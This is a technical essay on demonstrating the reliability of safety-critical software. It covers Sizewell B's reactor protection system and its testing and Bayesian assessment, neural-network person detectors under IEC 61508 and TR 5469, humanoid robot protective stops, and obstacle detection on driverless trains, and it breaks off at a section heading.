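Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor on the Suffolk coast in England that started up in 1995, relies on software to shut it down in an emergency. Because this software acts only when something has gone wrong, its limit is a probability of failure on demand rather than a rate per hour. The claim finally accepted was one failure in 1,000 demands (10⁻³), which is a thousand times looser than one in a million per demand and modest enough to check by testing.

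### What the protection system does

A reactor protection system compares plant signals, such as neutron flux and coolant temperature, with preset limits. Several redundant channels do this in parallel. When enough of them signal a trip, the control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction, and the system starts pumps and operates valves to deal with the fault. Welbourne estimates in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that about 80 conventional logic diagrams could represent these functions for a pressurised-water reactor. Most of the functions are fairly simple, but Sizewell B's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code.

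A demand on this system is a set of sensor readings that require it to shut the reactor down and keep it safe. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, treat successive demands as independent trials for two reasons. Demands are likely to be far apart in time, so conditions outside the system do not carry over from one to the next. The system also starts afresh after a trip, probably with no memory of what came before. They call independence an idealisation, but a reasonable one for a reactor.

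### Why the target changed

Littlewood (2000) recounts in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the software was originally supposed to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand, but the experts who reviewed the evidence agreed that it supported only 10⁻³. A re-examination of the whole plant's safety case then found that 10⁻³ was good enough.

It could be good enough because the software is not the only protection. Welbourne reports that many national regulators want the total frequency of radioactive releases from a plant to stay below about one in a million *per year*. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can happen up to ten times a year, so protection against them has to fail less than once in 10 million demands (10⁻⁷). Nobody would claim that level of reliability for one computer system. Sizewell B therefore has a much simpler secondary protection system that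 uses hard-wired circuits instead of software. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the primary system was to protect against all faults and the secondary against the "less unlikely" ones.

Some invented figures show how this division helps. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and only the primary system covers it, a PFD of 10⁻³ leaves one unprotected fault in 10 million years, a tenth of the plant's limit. With the primary system alone, a fault that occurs once in 100 years would go unprotected at ten times the limit, so it needs the secondary system as well.

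### The evidence for the licence

The regulator at the time, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, did not think anyone could calculate the software's PFD from its design, and it did not consider statistical testing proven enough to establish the figure. According to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the Inspectorate instead asked for a safety case with several separate lines of argument. The operator had to show that the developers had followed accepted standards, that each design feature traced back to a requirement, and that independent people had checked the work. The finished product then underwent a further independent assessment.

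Part of that assessment was static analysis, examining code without running it. Analysts used the MALPAS tools in what Littlewood describes as the largest exercise of its type ever attempted. Verification was still incomplete, because some of the more complex code could not be analysed. Engineers also checked that the machine code in the computers matched the reviewed source code, since a fault in the translation would make the review irrelevant. Welbourne puts the total effort at 250 person-years, or one person-year for every 400 lines.

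There was also a large programme of tests on running equipment. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes plans to connect a representative set of the equipment to a test harness built by Rolls-Royce and Associates. These tests were intensive, but Littlewood says they were not statistically representative of operational demands. They could reveal faults but not support a figure for the PFD, so the 10⁻³ in the safety case was an expert judgement.

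The Independent reported on an open letter in which the British Computer Society's task force on safety-critical software called the program too long and complex to be completely reliable. The task force suggested upgrading the hard-wired secondary system. A program can fall short of complete reliability and still meet a claim of 10⁻³, but the task force's objection supports the decision not to depend on software alone.

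### Simulating thousands of demands

The operator also volunteered to run a statistical test, separate from the licensing process. Littlewood and Wright describe the plan without naming the reactor, though the details match Sizewell B. The system would have to respond correctly to all 5,000 simulated demands. That is slightly more than the roughly 4,600 failure-free demands needed to show, with 99% confidence, that the probability of failure is no more than 10⁻³ per demand.

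To generate the demands, engineers first listed types of accident, such as a pipe break that lets coolant escape, and gave each a probability. They then set probabilities for details within each type, such as the size and position of the break. A program could use these probabilities to pick an accident type and its details at random and pass them to a plant simulator, which produced the sensor readings over time. The operator and the regulator agreed that the simulator was realistic enough and that they could tell in every case whether the system had responded correctly. The probabilities are the weakest part of this method. Real demands are too rare to estimate them from, so they come from engineers' analysis of what might go wrong, and the tests leave out any accident that nobody listed.

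Showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand takes ten times as many demands, about 46,000. Littlewood says engineers ran such a test on the Sizewell B software after licensing, but does not describe any discrepancies. If the software passed every demand, the test supported the stricter target the experts had been unwilling to accept.

*Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes a discrepancy found in recent, smaller-scale testing at EDF Energy, which now operates Britain's nuclear power stations. Engineers ran about 3,000 tests on each of two devices that work in sequence, a detector that senses rapid changes in strain and a unit that raises the alarm. The detector failed to respond to some changes just beyond its trip level because an undocumented feature rounded a time setting down to the nearest five seconds. The engineers changed the configuration, ran a fresh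 set of tests and saw no failures.

The alarm unit took longer than expected to respond and to restart after losing power. EDF discussed the delays with the manufacturer, accepted them and added them to the operating instructions. Engineers sometimes have to judge whether a test result counts as a failure, and a lenient judgement lowers the estimated PFD. The engineers checked another device, a controller for a pressure-relief valve, by comparing each of its responses with those of a computer model and of the old controller it was replacing.

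The target for the strain detector and alarm unit together was only 10⁻² per demand. Each test of the detector lasted about a minute, so 3,000 tests took roughly 50 hours. At that speed, the 46,000 tests needed for 10⁻⁴ would take a month, and the 4.6 million needed for one in a million would take almost nine years on one test rig.

### When a test fails

Suppose the protection software fails on the 1,000th of 4,602 planned test demands. A nuclear regulator will not license software with a known fault, so the developers have to repair it. The usual proposal was then to treat the repaired program as new and repeat the original test. This ignores the failure, which is evidence that the software or the people who wrote it are not as good as hoped, though it may seem cautious because it also gives no credit for the 999 successes. Littlewood and Wright point out that if the same test is repeated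 enough times, a program will eventually pass even if nobody fixes anything.

Their alternative uses Bayesian statistics. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the PFD, and updates it as results arrive. Their prior treats every PFD from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* demands with *r* failures, the probability of each value *p* is proportional to *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʳ. The test ends when there is at least a 99% probability that the PFD is below 10⁻³. With no failures, that takes 4,602 demands, one fewer than in the conventional calculation. With one failure, it takes 6,635 in total, so the program that failed on demand 1,000 must handle 5,635 more without failing again.

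Oddly, under this rule a program that fails on demand 4,000 needs only 2,635 more demands, so the second test is shorter than the first. Littlewood and Wright prefer to state the requirement as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. After *n* demands without failure, the chance of no failures in the next *m* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), and 4,602 demands are again enough. But one failure now raises the total to 9,229. The program that failed on demand 1,000 needs 8,229 more, and even a failure on the last of the 4,602 demands makes the second test longer than the first.

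They have another reason for preferring predictions. Someone who is 99% confident that the PFD is below 10⁻³ may treat it as 10⁻³, but the remaining 1% chance covers every value from 10⁻³ up to 1 (certain failure).

Both rules assume that the repair leaves the PFD unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair works, but a bad repair could make the program much worse, and Littlewood and Wright admit that their model does not allow for this. Repeating the original test at least examines the repaired program from scratch. Requiring whichever test is longer would be safest, though even that is not based on a formal model of bad repairs.

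### Taking the worst case

Treating every PFD as equally likely means being 99.9% sure, before any testing, that the software is worse than 10⁻³, even though the assumption looks neutral. Few assessors would hold exactly that view, and fewer could justify a full probability distribution. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the probability that the PFD lies in each of a few ranges. Many priors fit those statements, so the method updates all of them with the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

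*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that the worst prior puts all the probability for each range at a single point. When the tests show no failures, the important point is a PFD low enough that the software could plausibly have passed them, but high enough that a later failure is likely.

They compare their method with Littlewood and Wright's, using three PFD ranges: below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Each range gets the probability it would have if all PFDs were equally likely, so the highest range gets 99.99%. The table gives the total number of demands needed, including failed ones.

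| Failures | 99% confidence that PFD is below 10⁻³, all PFDs equally likely | 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands, all PFDs equally likely | Same prediction, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,602 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| One | 6,635 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| Two | 8,402 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

In this example, the method needs ten times as much testing as the even spread when there are no failures. This is because the even spread puts most of its probability on very bad software, which a few hundred tests can rule out, while the worst case puts almost all of it on software with a PFD of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which takes many more tests to rule out.

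The method can greatly reduce the testing needed if the assessor starts with a strong favourable belief. Suppose that an assessor is 90% sure the program has no faults and makes no claim about its PFD if it does have faults. By Salako and Muhammad's formula, about 160 demands without failure then justify the same prediction, instead of 4,602. The reduction comes entirely from the 90% belief, which needs its own evidence. A single failure would prove that the program has faults. Because the assessor has not ruled out a PFD close to 1, the guaranteed chance of future success would then drop to zero, and no number of later successes could raise it.

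Doubts about whether tests are independent can reduce confidence further. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that the result of one test may influence the next. With some starting beliefs, a very long run of successes eventually *lowers* the assessor's worst-case confidence, because the run may be evidence that results tend to repeat rather than that the software is reliable. This effect depends on the starting beliefs, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes a different set that gives nearly the same confidence as assuming independence.

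Salako and Muhammad mention protection functions in autonomous vehicles as a possible application, but their results are calculations, not tests of a trained model. Machine learning would be a difficult case because hardly anyone would say a neural network is 90% likely to be free of faults. The assessor would need good evidence for some weaker belief, such as a low PFD.

### Multiplying two claims

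Multiplying the failure probabilities of the primary and secondary systems is valid only if the systems fail independently. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs did not fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues, writing for a study group that advised the UK's nuclear safety authorities, called claims of extreme reliability "not believable" if they depend on two software systems failing independently.

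Other countries were more willing to multiply the failure probabilities of separate systems. Welbourne understood that France claimed about 10⁻⁴ per demand for its computer-based protection system and 10⁻² for a separate computer-based support system, and treated them as independent, which gives a combined failure probability of one in a million. At Darlington in Canada, the operator claimed about 10⁻⁴ for each of two computer-based shutdown systems. Testers demonstrated about 10,000 successful trips using randomly generated plant conditions. By the usual formula, 10,000 failure-free tests support a PFD of only 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, so the tests alone did not establish the 10⁻⁴ claim for even one system.

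A hard-wired secondary system makes independence more plausible but does not guarantee it. According to Welbourne, the draft of IEC 61508 allowed two systems' failure probabilities to be multiplied only if the systems used different technologies, made the plant safe in different ways, and were physically separate. Dropping control rods and injecting boron into the coolant, for example, are different ways to stop the reaction. An earthquake or a fire could still disable both systems unless their designers had protected against it.

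Littlewood offers a more careful argument, related to Rushby's idea of estimating the chance that software is perfect. Nobody would believe that 100,000 lines of code are perfect, but a very simple secondary system might be. Assume the worst about an imperfect secondary, namely that it fails every time the primary does. Then

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(secondary is imperfect).

If the primary's failure probability is 10⁻⁴ per demand and there is a 1-in-100 chance that the secondary is imperfect, the combined figure is 10⁻⁶ per demand. With the 10⁻³ accepted at Sizewell B, it would be 10⁻⁵. Multiplying the two numbers assumes only that a flaw in the secondary's design is unrelated to whether the primary fails on a given demand. This is easier to believe than that two systems fail independently, but a shared mistake about what the plant needs would still make the assumption false.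 The 1 in 100 is a judgement about design, so wear in the secondary's hardware needs a separate figure.

### What regulators accept now

The UK's limit has not changed since the 1990s. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's current guide for inspectors, treats a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand as the lowest anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a robust justification, the claimed probability should be no lower than about 3 × 10⁻¹, or three failures in ten demands. The guide allows for a limit below 10⁻⁴ if software engineering improves.

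The justification still has two main parts: evidence that the developers worked to a high standard, and independent checks of the finished product. ONR highly recommends statistical testing, and says about 46,000 failure-free tests are needed to show a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, but it wants the case for the software to rest mainly on engineering evidence. If the independent checks find a significant number of faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine how the developers worked, look for similar errors elsewhere and repeat as many of the checks as necessary. Where the most important safety functions need two different systems and one uses a computer, ONR expects the other not to.

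Hinkley Point C, the nuclear plant under construction in Somerset, has a large software-based protection system in the highest safety class. Functional testing was under way when inspectors visited the test facility in Germany in March 2024, and ONR (2024) said that testing played a significant role in the safety justification. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has supported research on a method much like the one used at Sizewell B. According to the NRC, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory simulated accident scenarios from a test reactor's risk assessment to produce inputs for the reactor's digital safety system.

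Rules for AI are less settled. In March 2026, ONR published an updated route map for regulating AI in the nuclear industry, with suggested elements of an assessment framework and plans for further work (ONR, 2026). A neural network in a safety system would still be a computer-based system, so the 10⁻⁴ limit would presumably apply to it. A standard of one failure per million demands would be a hundred times stricter than the best claim ONR currently expects for any single computer-based system.

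## A machine that stops for people: neural networks under IEC 61508

Many industrial robots and presses must stop when a person comes too close. The usual sensor is a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening that stops the machine when anything interrupts a beam. A camera with a neural network could tell a person from a pallet and watch a whole area instead of one opening. People approach such machines far more than once a year, so the safety function works in high-demand mode, and engineers measure its reliability in dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

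Two machinery standards apply the ideas of IEC 61508 to this kind of equipment. IEC 62061 uses SIL 1 to SIL 3, while ISO 13849-1 uses its own performance levels (PL), from PL a to PL e, the strictest. One dangerous failure in a million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour) is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and between PL c and PL d. A conventional stopping function can fail dangerously much less often than that, and engineers can show this by adding up the failure rates of its parts.

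### Adding up the hardware

A stopping function needs a sensor, a controller that triggers the stop, and an actuator that carries it out. If any of them fails dangerously, the machine keeps moving, so their failure rates add. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) reproduce a worked example from Siemens, their employer, in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Its sensor is an emergency-stop button rather than a light curtain, but the method is the same. Its actuator is a pair of contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the power.

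| Part | Dangerous failures per hour, ISO 13849-1 | Dangerous failures per hour, IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor: emergency-stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Actuator: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first total amounts to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous running. That would fit the SIL 4 band, but Siemens rates the function at SIL 3 and PL e, the highest levels in the machinery standards. The two methods' results for the same pair of contactors differ by a factor of five, which indicates how precise such figures are.

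The contactors fail through wear, so their failure rate can be measured. Suppose that 10% of contactors of a certain type fail dangerously within 1.37 million operations, and that the machine switches them once an hour. Each contactor has a dangerous failure rate of 0.1 ÷ 1.37 million, or 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the controller detects a stuck contactor the next time it switches, the machine becomes dangerous only if both stick within the same hour. If the failures are independent, this happens at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour, which is negligible.

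Common-cause failures matter far more. The IEC 62061 calculation assumes that 10% of dangerous failures disable both contactors at once, for example because both overheat. A tenth of 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour is 7.3 × 10⁻⁹, the figure in the table. The contactor data are illustrative, but they show that common-cause failures can account for nearly all the remaining risk in a redundant pair.

ISO 13849-1 uses similar information in a different form. An engineer determines how redundant the design is, how long each channel lasts on average before a dangerous failure, and what fraction of dangerous failures the system detects. In the Siemens example, this fraction is at least 99% for the button and the contactors. The engineer also scores the design against a checklist of protections against common-cause failures, and a redundant design needs at least 65 points.

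### A missed person is not a hardware failure

If a camera and a neural network replace the button, an engineer can still estimate how often the camera, cables and computer will break, and add those rates to the total. But the network can miss a person even when every component works. The calculation doesn't include these misses because they are systematic failures.

A simple formula shows what is missing. Let *h* be the hardware's dangerous failure rate per hour, *d* the number of times an hour that a person enters the danger area, and *m* the probability that the network misses the person or reacts too late. If every miss is dangerous, then

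PFH = *h* + *dm*.

Assume, generously, that the camera and its computer are as reliable as the button, so that *h* is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. If one person an hour enters the area, the limits for the whole function lead to these limits for the network:

| Level to reach | Upper limit, dangerous failures per hour | Highest allowed miss rate per entry | Failure-free entries needed for 95% confidence |
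|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 or PL d | 10⁻⁶ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 million |
| SIL 3 or PL e | 10⁻⁷ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 32 million |

One miss in a million *entries* would therefore put this machine just outside SIL 2, and the network would contribute 136 times as much risk as all the hardware. If people enter ten times an hour, the network's miss rate per entry has to be ten times lower to reach the same level.

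Each trial in such a test is a whole entry rather than a single image, because a network that misses someone in one image may well miss them in the next. A team that staged one entry a minute, day and night, would need seven months to support a claim of SIL 1, nearly six years for SIL 2 and 61 years for SIL 3. The entries would also have to match the factory's mix of clothing, postures, lighting and obstructions.

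A late detection can be as bad as a miss. The standard for positioning protective devices, ISO 13855, sets the minimum distance between the sensor's detection line and the hazard at

S = *KT* + *C*,

where *T* is the total time from detection to standstill, *K* is 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person, and *C* allows for how far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it. Every extra tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres. If a designer reduces false alarms by waiting for three positive images in a row, at ten images a second, the machine needs 32 centimetres more space.

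Some safety engineers reject this kind of calculation for AI. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that methods built on random part failures do not suit machine learning. Software fails because of its design, so in Khlaaf's view measuring its safety through random failures is technically infeasible and would not reveal the design problems. Khlaaf is right about component data, since no catalogue lists a neural network's wear rate. But a miss rate per entry is still meaningful, for the reason Butler and Finelli gave: people arrive in unpredictable ways, and some of those ways cause the network to miss them. The rate applies only to one network in one workplace, and it does not explain why the misses happen.

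### What the software standard takes for granted

IEC 61508 gives no failure rate for conventional software either. Manufacturers instead base their claims on following the standard's requirements, including the programming practices in Part 3, which become more demanding as the target gets stricter. The standard calls the result "systematic capability", a measure of confidence that the developers have avoided or controlled systematic faults.

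The IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 arranges the techniques by stage of development. Most stages take something for granted that a trained network does not provide:

| Stage | What the techniques assume | What happens with a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Someone can write down the correct response to each kind of input | Example images replace most of the specification |
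| Architecture and detailed design | Each module has its own job | Most behaviour depends on very many weights together |
| Programming language and coding standards | Engineers can read the code | They can read the program that runs the network, but the learned weights mean little to them |
| Module testing | Coverage shows which parts of the program the tests have missed | One image may run almost every line |
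| Verification and static analysis | Reviewers can compare the program with its specification | They have no complete specification to compare it with |
| Modification | Engineers can trace the effects of a change | Retraining can change every weight |
| Support tools | Engineers can check a tool's output against its input | The training software's output has no readable original |

The missing specification is the most serious problem, because several other techniques depend on it. Unlike "Stop if the beam is interrupted", "Stop if there is a person" is not a complete rule, because nobody can define a person in terms of pixel values. Developers can list cases the network must handle, such as children, wheelchair users and people carrying large boxes, but any list will be incomplete. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as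 TR 5469, warns that if the training data leave out important cases, the resulting model will be wrong. Adding more examples of common cases can make the problem worse, because it steers the model away from rare but real ones.

Code coverage is much less useful for testing neural networks than for testing ordinary software, where a line that no test has run is an obvious place to look for faults. Many image networks perform the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty floor can run nearly all the code. Testers could instead record which artificial neurons switch on, but a network with 1,000 on-off neurons has about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations, and no test set will cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

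The tools that produce a neural network are also harder to check. At Sizewell B, engineers could compare the machine code with the reviewed source code. Training software turns images and labels into weights, with no reviewed source code to compare them with. After retraining, engineers can't check only the part that changed, as they might with ordinary software.

The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes a gap between the methods used to build AI and those recommended in safety standards. It says developers will have to close the gap with alternative safety arguments, and that there are no agreed norms for good practice yet. It also notes that safety arguments traditionally rely on showing that a system is deterministic. A network with fixed weights can meet that condition, since it can give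 the same answer each time it receives the same image, but nobody can tell from the weights what it will do with a new image.

Developers can still follow some of Part 3. They can apply coding standards to the program that loads the camera image and runs the network, and they can control versions of the training data as strictly as those of source code. These practices may prevent many mistakes, but they don't meet all the requirements, so the manufacturer cannot use the standard's usual route from good practice to a claimed failure rate.

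### Three classes of AI technology

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers little help, and engineers have generally read it as advising against AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC note that some other standards explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 takes a more permissive approach, but as a technical report it contains information rather than requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far existing functional-safety methods can deal with it:

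- Class I technology can meet the existing standards.
- Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- Class III technology cannot meet them, and no adequate set of additional methods is available.

A model is easier to justify when science already explains the relationship it has learned. A small model that predicts a motor's temperature from its current and speed could plausibly belong in class I, because engineers can check it against known physics. No comparable theory describes what people look like to a camera, so a person-detecting network would belong in class II at best, and in class III if its developers could not find convincing methods.

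The report also sorts uses of AI by their role in the safety function. A network that determines when to stop the robot has a direct role. One that only checks for signs of a failing sensor has a smaller role. One that steers the robot while a separate conventional system protects people may have no role. Developers can also use AI as a design tool. TR 5469 gives only a qualitative rating of the relative risk for each combination of class and use.

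When a technology cannot directly meet the existing standards, the report divides its development and use into collecting the data, training the model and producing outputs. Developers choose the properties that matter at each stage and derive acceptance criteria for them. For a person detector, one criterion for the data might be a minimum number of images of people kneeling in poor light. These criteria replace part of the missing specification with something an assessor can check, but someone still has to anticipate which situations they should cover.

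TR 5469 also describes ways to design the surrounding system so that a wrong output does less harm. A supervision function, like the guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, can keep the AI's behaviour within fixed limits. A simple program can check a robot arm's speed and position, but not whether an image contains a person.

Another method is to detect problems and switch to a fallback, such as stopping the machine. A monitor might detect a dirty lens or an image unlike anything in the training data. But the monitor can fail too, particularly when the image looks ordinary and the network has mistaken a person in it for part of the background.

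Two redundant networks may miss the same people, much as Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. Two copies of the same network, given the same images, share every miss. Pairing a thermal camera with an ordinary one is better because they don't have all the same weaknesses, but the designers would still need evidence of how often both fail. They cannot assume the 10% used in the contactor calculation.

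### The third edition of IEC 61508

The next edition of IEC 61508 will refer to these classes but leave nearly all the detail to other documents. Part 1 of the IEC's 2025 draft covers class I technology, but it covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that follows up TR 5469. Class III appears only in a note that lets engineers apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class. A computer running a class III network could therefore have a SIL even though the network does not.

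The IEC's draft of Part 3 contradicts this by listing class III among the technologies it covers. The two parts also give different clause numbers for the class definitions, so the contradiction may be a drafting mistake. Including class III would make little practical difference, because Part 3 has no AI requirements of its own and refers readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440.

Final voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, the same day as voting on Parts 2, 5 and 7. Part 3 reached the final approval stage in June. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. The IEC's summary of the version of Part 1 put to the vote confirms that the scope contains a clarification about AI and that further guidance is in other documents, but it does not specify which classes the standard covers. Until the new edition is published, developers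 should treat the position of class III as unsettled.

TS 22440 will have three parts. Part 1 sets requirements and Part 2 gives guidance, according to notices from the German and British standards bodies, DIN and BSI, both titled *Artificial intelligence*. Both parts cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a project in May 2024. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508 could therefore appear before the complete specification it relies on for class II.

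Neither document seems likely to supply a standard failure rate for neural networks. For class II, the most likely outcome is a longer list of practices that entitle a developer to claim a numerical target. Following those practices can improve a network and make its development easier to inspect, but only testing or experience in use can show whether the network misses fewer than one person in a million.

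### Leaving the safety claim to a simple device

Many designers avoid the problem by keeping AI out of the safety function. The network plans the robot's work, and a light curtain or another conventional device stops the robot if someone comes too close. The SIL or performance level applies only to the conventional part and is calculated much as in the Siemens example.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a similar project. The German research institute developed a safety architecture for Hitachi so that manufacturers can safely add AI-based controls to industrial robots. Most factory robots follow fixed programs and cannot adjust when material quality varies, which leads to defects and downtime. AI control could make them more flexible, but manufacturers first need a way to limit the consequences of a bad command.

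Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, argues more broadly that making AI itself safer is important but insufficient (*Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler*, "We must build systems that tolerate AI failing", Digi.no, 2026). If an autonomous ship misreads its surroundings and sets a dangerous course, the ship's other systems must detect the danger and intervene. This is good advice when those systems can do so without relying on the same AI.

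Public examples of an AI person detector with a claimed SIL or performance level are hard to find. Ding and colleagues' robot has a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and software that stops the robot when the lidar detects an obstacle. This function may well prevent collisions, but they deliberately leave it out of their safety argument and calculation because they have not established its performance level, how many of its own faults it detects, or whether it is independent of the other protection.

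The conventional solution reduces production because a light curtain stops the machine for pallets as well as people. Machinery rules also forbid an automatic restart after an emergency stop, and in Ding and colleagues' cell an operator has to reset the system after every stop. If deliveries interrupt the beams six times an hour and each reset takes a minute, the machine loses a tenth of its working time, even though nobody is in danger. A network that recognised pallets could avoid these stops, but only if it were allowed to override the light curtain. The network would then be part of the safety function again, and if it mistook a person for a pallet, that person could be killed.

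An AI camera without safety credit also can't reduce the floor space the cell needs. A designer might use the camera to slow the robot as someone approaches, with the light curtain as a final safeguard. This can make hard stops less frequent, but the designer still has to assume that the camera may miss the person and that the robot will be moving at full speed when the person breaks the beams. The light curtain therefore has to stand as far from the robot as it would without the camera.

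Designers can let the network stop the machine in addition to the light curtain. If the network misses a person, the risk is no higher than with the light curtain alone, but every false alarm stops production. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 images stops the machine 3.6 times an hour, and even a rate of one in a million stops it about every 28 hours. Lowering the network's detection threshold reduces misses but makes false alarms more common, and workers who face constant false alarms have a reason to bypass the device.

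None of this helps if only AI can do the detection. A light curtain that guards a doorway, for example, cannot find a person standing among moving vehicles in an open yard. The designer then has to accept a less capable machine, keep people out altogether, or make a safety claim for the network. Researchers working on driverless trains have tried the last option by giving a network a share of the permitted hazard rate.

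### When cutting the power is dangerous

Conventional protection also assumes that the machine has a safe state it can reach easily. A press or a fixed robot arm stops when it loses power, and stays stopped. A walking humanoid robot falls over, because it has to keep working even to stand still. Ding and colleagues call this difference the "fail-passive gap".

They studied it with a Unitree G1 EDU, a commercial humanoid that picked up and dropped small cubes in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor partly enclosed the workspace, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When a person broke the beams or pressed the emergency stop, a safety controller sent the robot a wireless command to stop walking and stand in balance. A timer also stopped the robot if it lost contact with the controller.

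All the parts that act before the controller sends the command are conventional, and engineers can add up their failure rates. Ding and colleagues have not yet done so for their own equipment, and the totals from the Siemens example would not apply to it. If the installed light curtain has a lower rating than the emergency-stop button, for instance, it limits the rating of the whole function.

The larger obstacle is the actuator. In the Siemens example, the contactors fail dangerously at 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour by the ISO 13849-1 method. In the humanoid, the robot's own balancing software has to do their job, and it runs on an ordinary computer without a safety rating. Nobody has established the software's dangerous failure rate, so the total PFH cannot be calculated. The software also has to keep the robot upright for as long as someone is nearby, whereas contactors can stay open without further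 action.

A more abrupt stop is not always safer, because it can knock a walking robot off balance. If the robot has one foot in the air when the stop command arrives, it generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. The stopping time therefore depends on where the robot is in its stride, and designers have to plan for the slowest case.

Ding and colleagues put the mechanical stop at 0.3 to 1.0 seconds and the worst-case total, from detection to standstill, at about 1.1 seconds. That total appears to use a wireless delay of 39 milliseconds, but the timer allows up to 192 milliseconds before it forces a stop, which would raise the total to about 1.27 seconds. Under the ISO 13855 formula, a walking person covers 1.8 metres in 1.1 seconds and 2.0 metres in 1.27 seconds. These distances are large for a workspace only 3 metres long, and the distance needed increases if the robot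 is also walking towards the person.

The researchers cut the robot's communications in four different ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, it came to a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds without toppling. This shows that the design can work, but 12 successes only support a 95% confidence upper limit of about 22% on the probability that the robot fails to stop safely when it loses communication. Supporting a limit of 10%, the loosest in the SIL table for low-demand functions, would take about 30 successes in a row.

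Separately, three of the same researchers and other colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop safely from its current position, so that the robot can start stopping in time. Ding and colleagues think this could reduce the risk, but the network outputs a probability learned from data, which does not by itself give a certifiable failure rate. They make no SIL or PL claim for the complete robot. For now, they suggest limiting its walking speed and how often it has to make a protective stop, and physically protecting people from a fall.

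## Driverless trains: detecting obstacles on the track

Railways set a tolerable hazard rate for each safety function, the highest acceptable rate of dangerous failures per hour. The SIL bands for these rates match the PFH bands in IEC 61508, so one dangerous failure in a million hours (10⁻⁶ per hour) is again the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking, which prevents trains from taking conflicting routes, is SIL 4 and door control is SIL 3. The limit for each level applies to a single function, so a train with ten functions, each at the upper limit of SIL 3 (10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour), could have a dangerous failure once in a million hours.

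### Why obstacle detection is new

Signalling keeps trains apart very well. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, cites figures for railway deaths in the European Union in 2021, excluding suicides. Miscellaneous accidents and collisions between trains together caused only 1.2% of these deaths, while moving trains hitting people caused 64.5% and accidents at level crossings 34.3%.

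Train drivers watch the track for people, cars and fallen trees. Driverless metros use barriers such as platform doors to keep obstacles off the track, but Tagiew considers it uneconomic to fence off main lines. A driverless train on an open line therefore needs another way to detect obstacles.

A driverless train's obstacle-detection system needs a long range because a train takes about five times as far to stop as a road vehicle. A train travelling at 130 km/h and decelerating at 1 m/s² needs 652 metres. In German field tests, drivers detected a person at a median distance of 240 metres in daylight and less than 60 metres at night. If that train started braking 240 metres from a person, it would still be travelling at about 103 km/h when it reached them, so warning the person with the horn may matter more than braking.

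### Drivers as a benchmark

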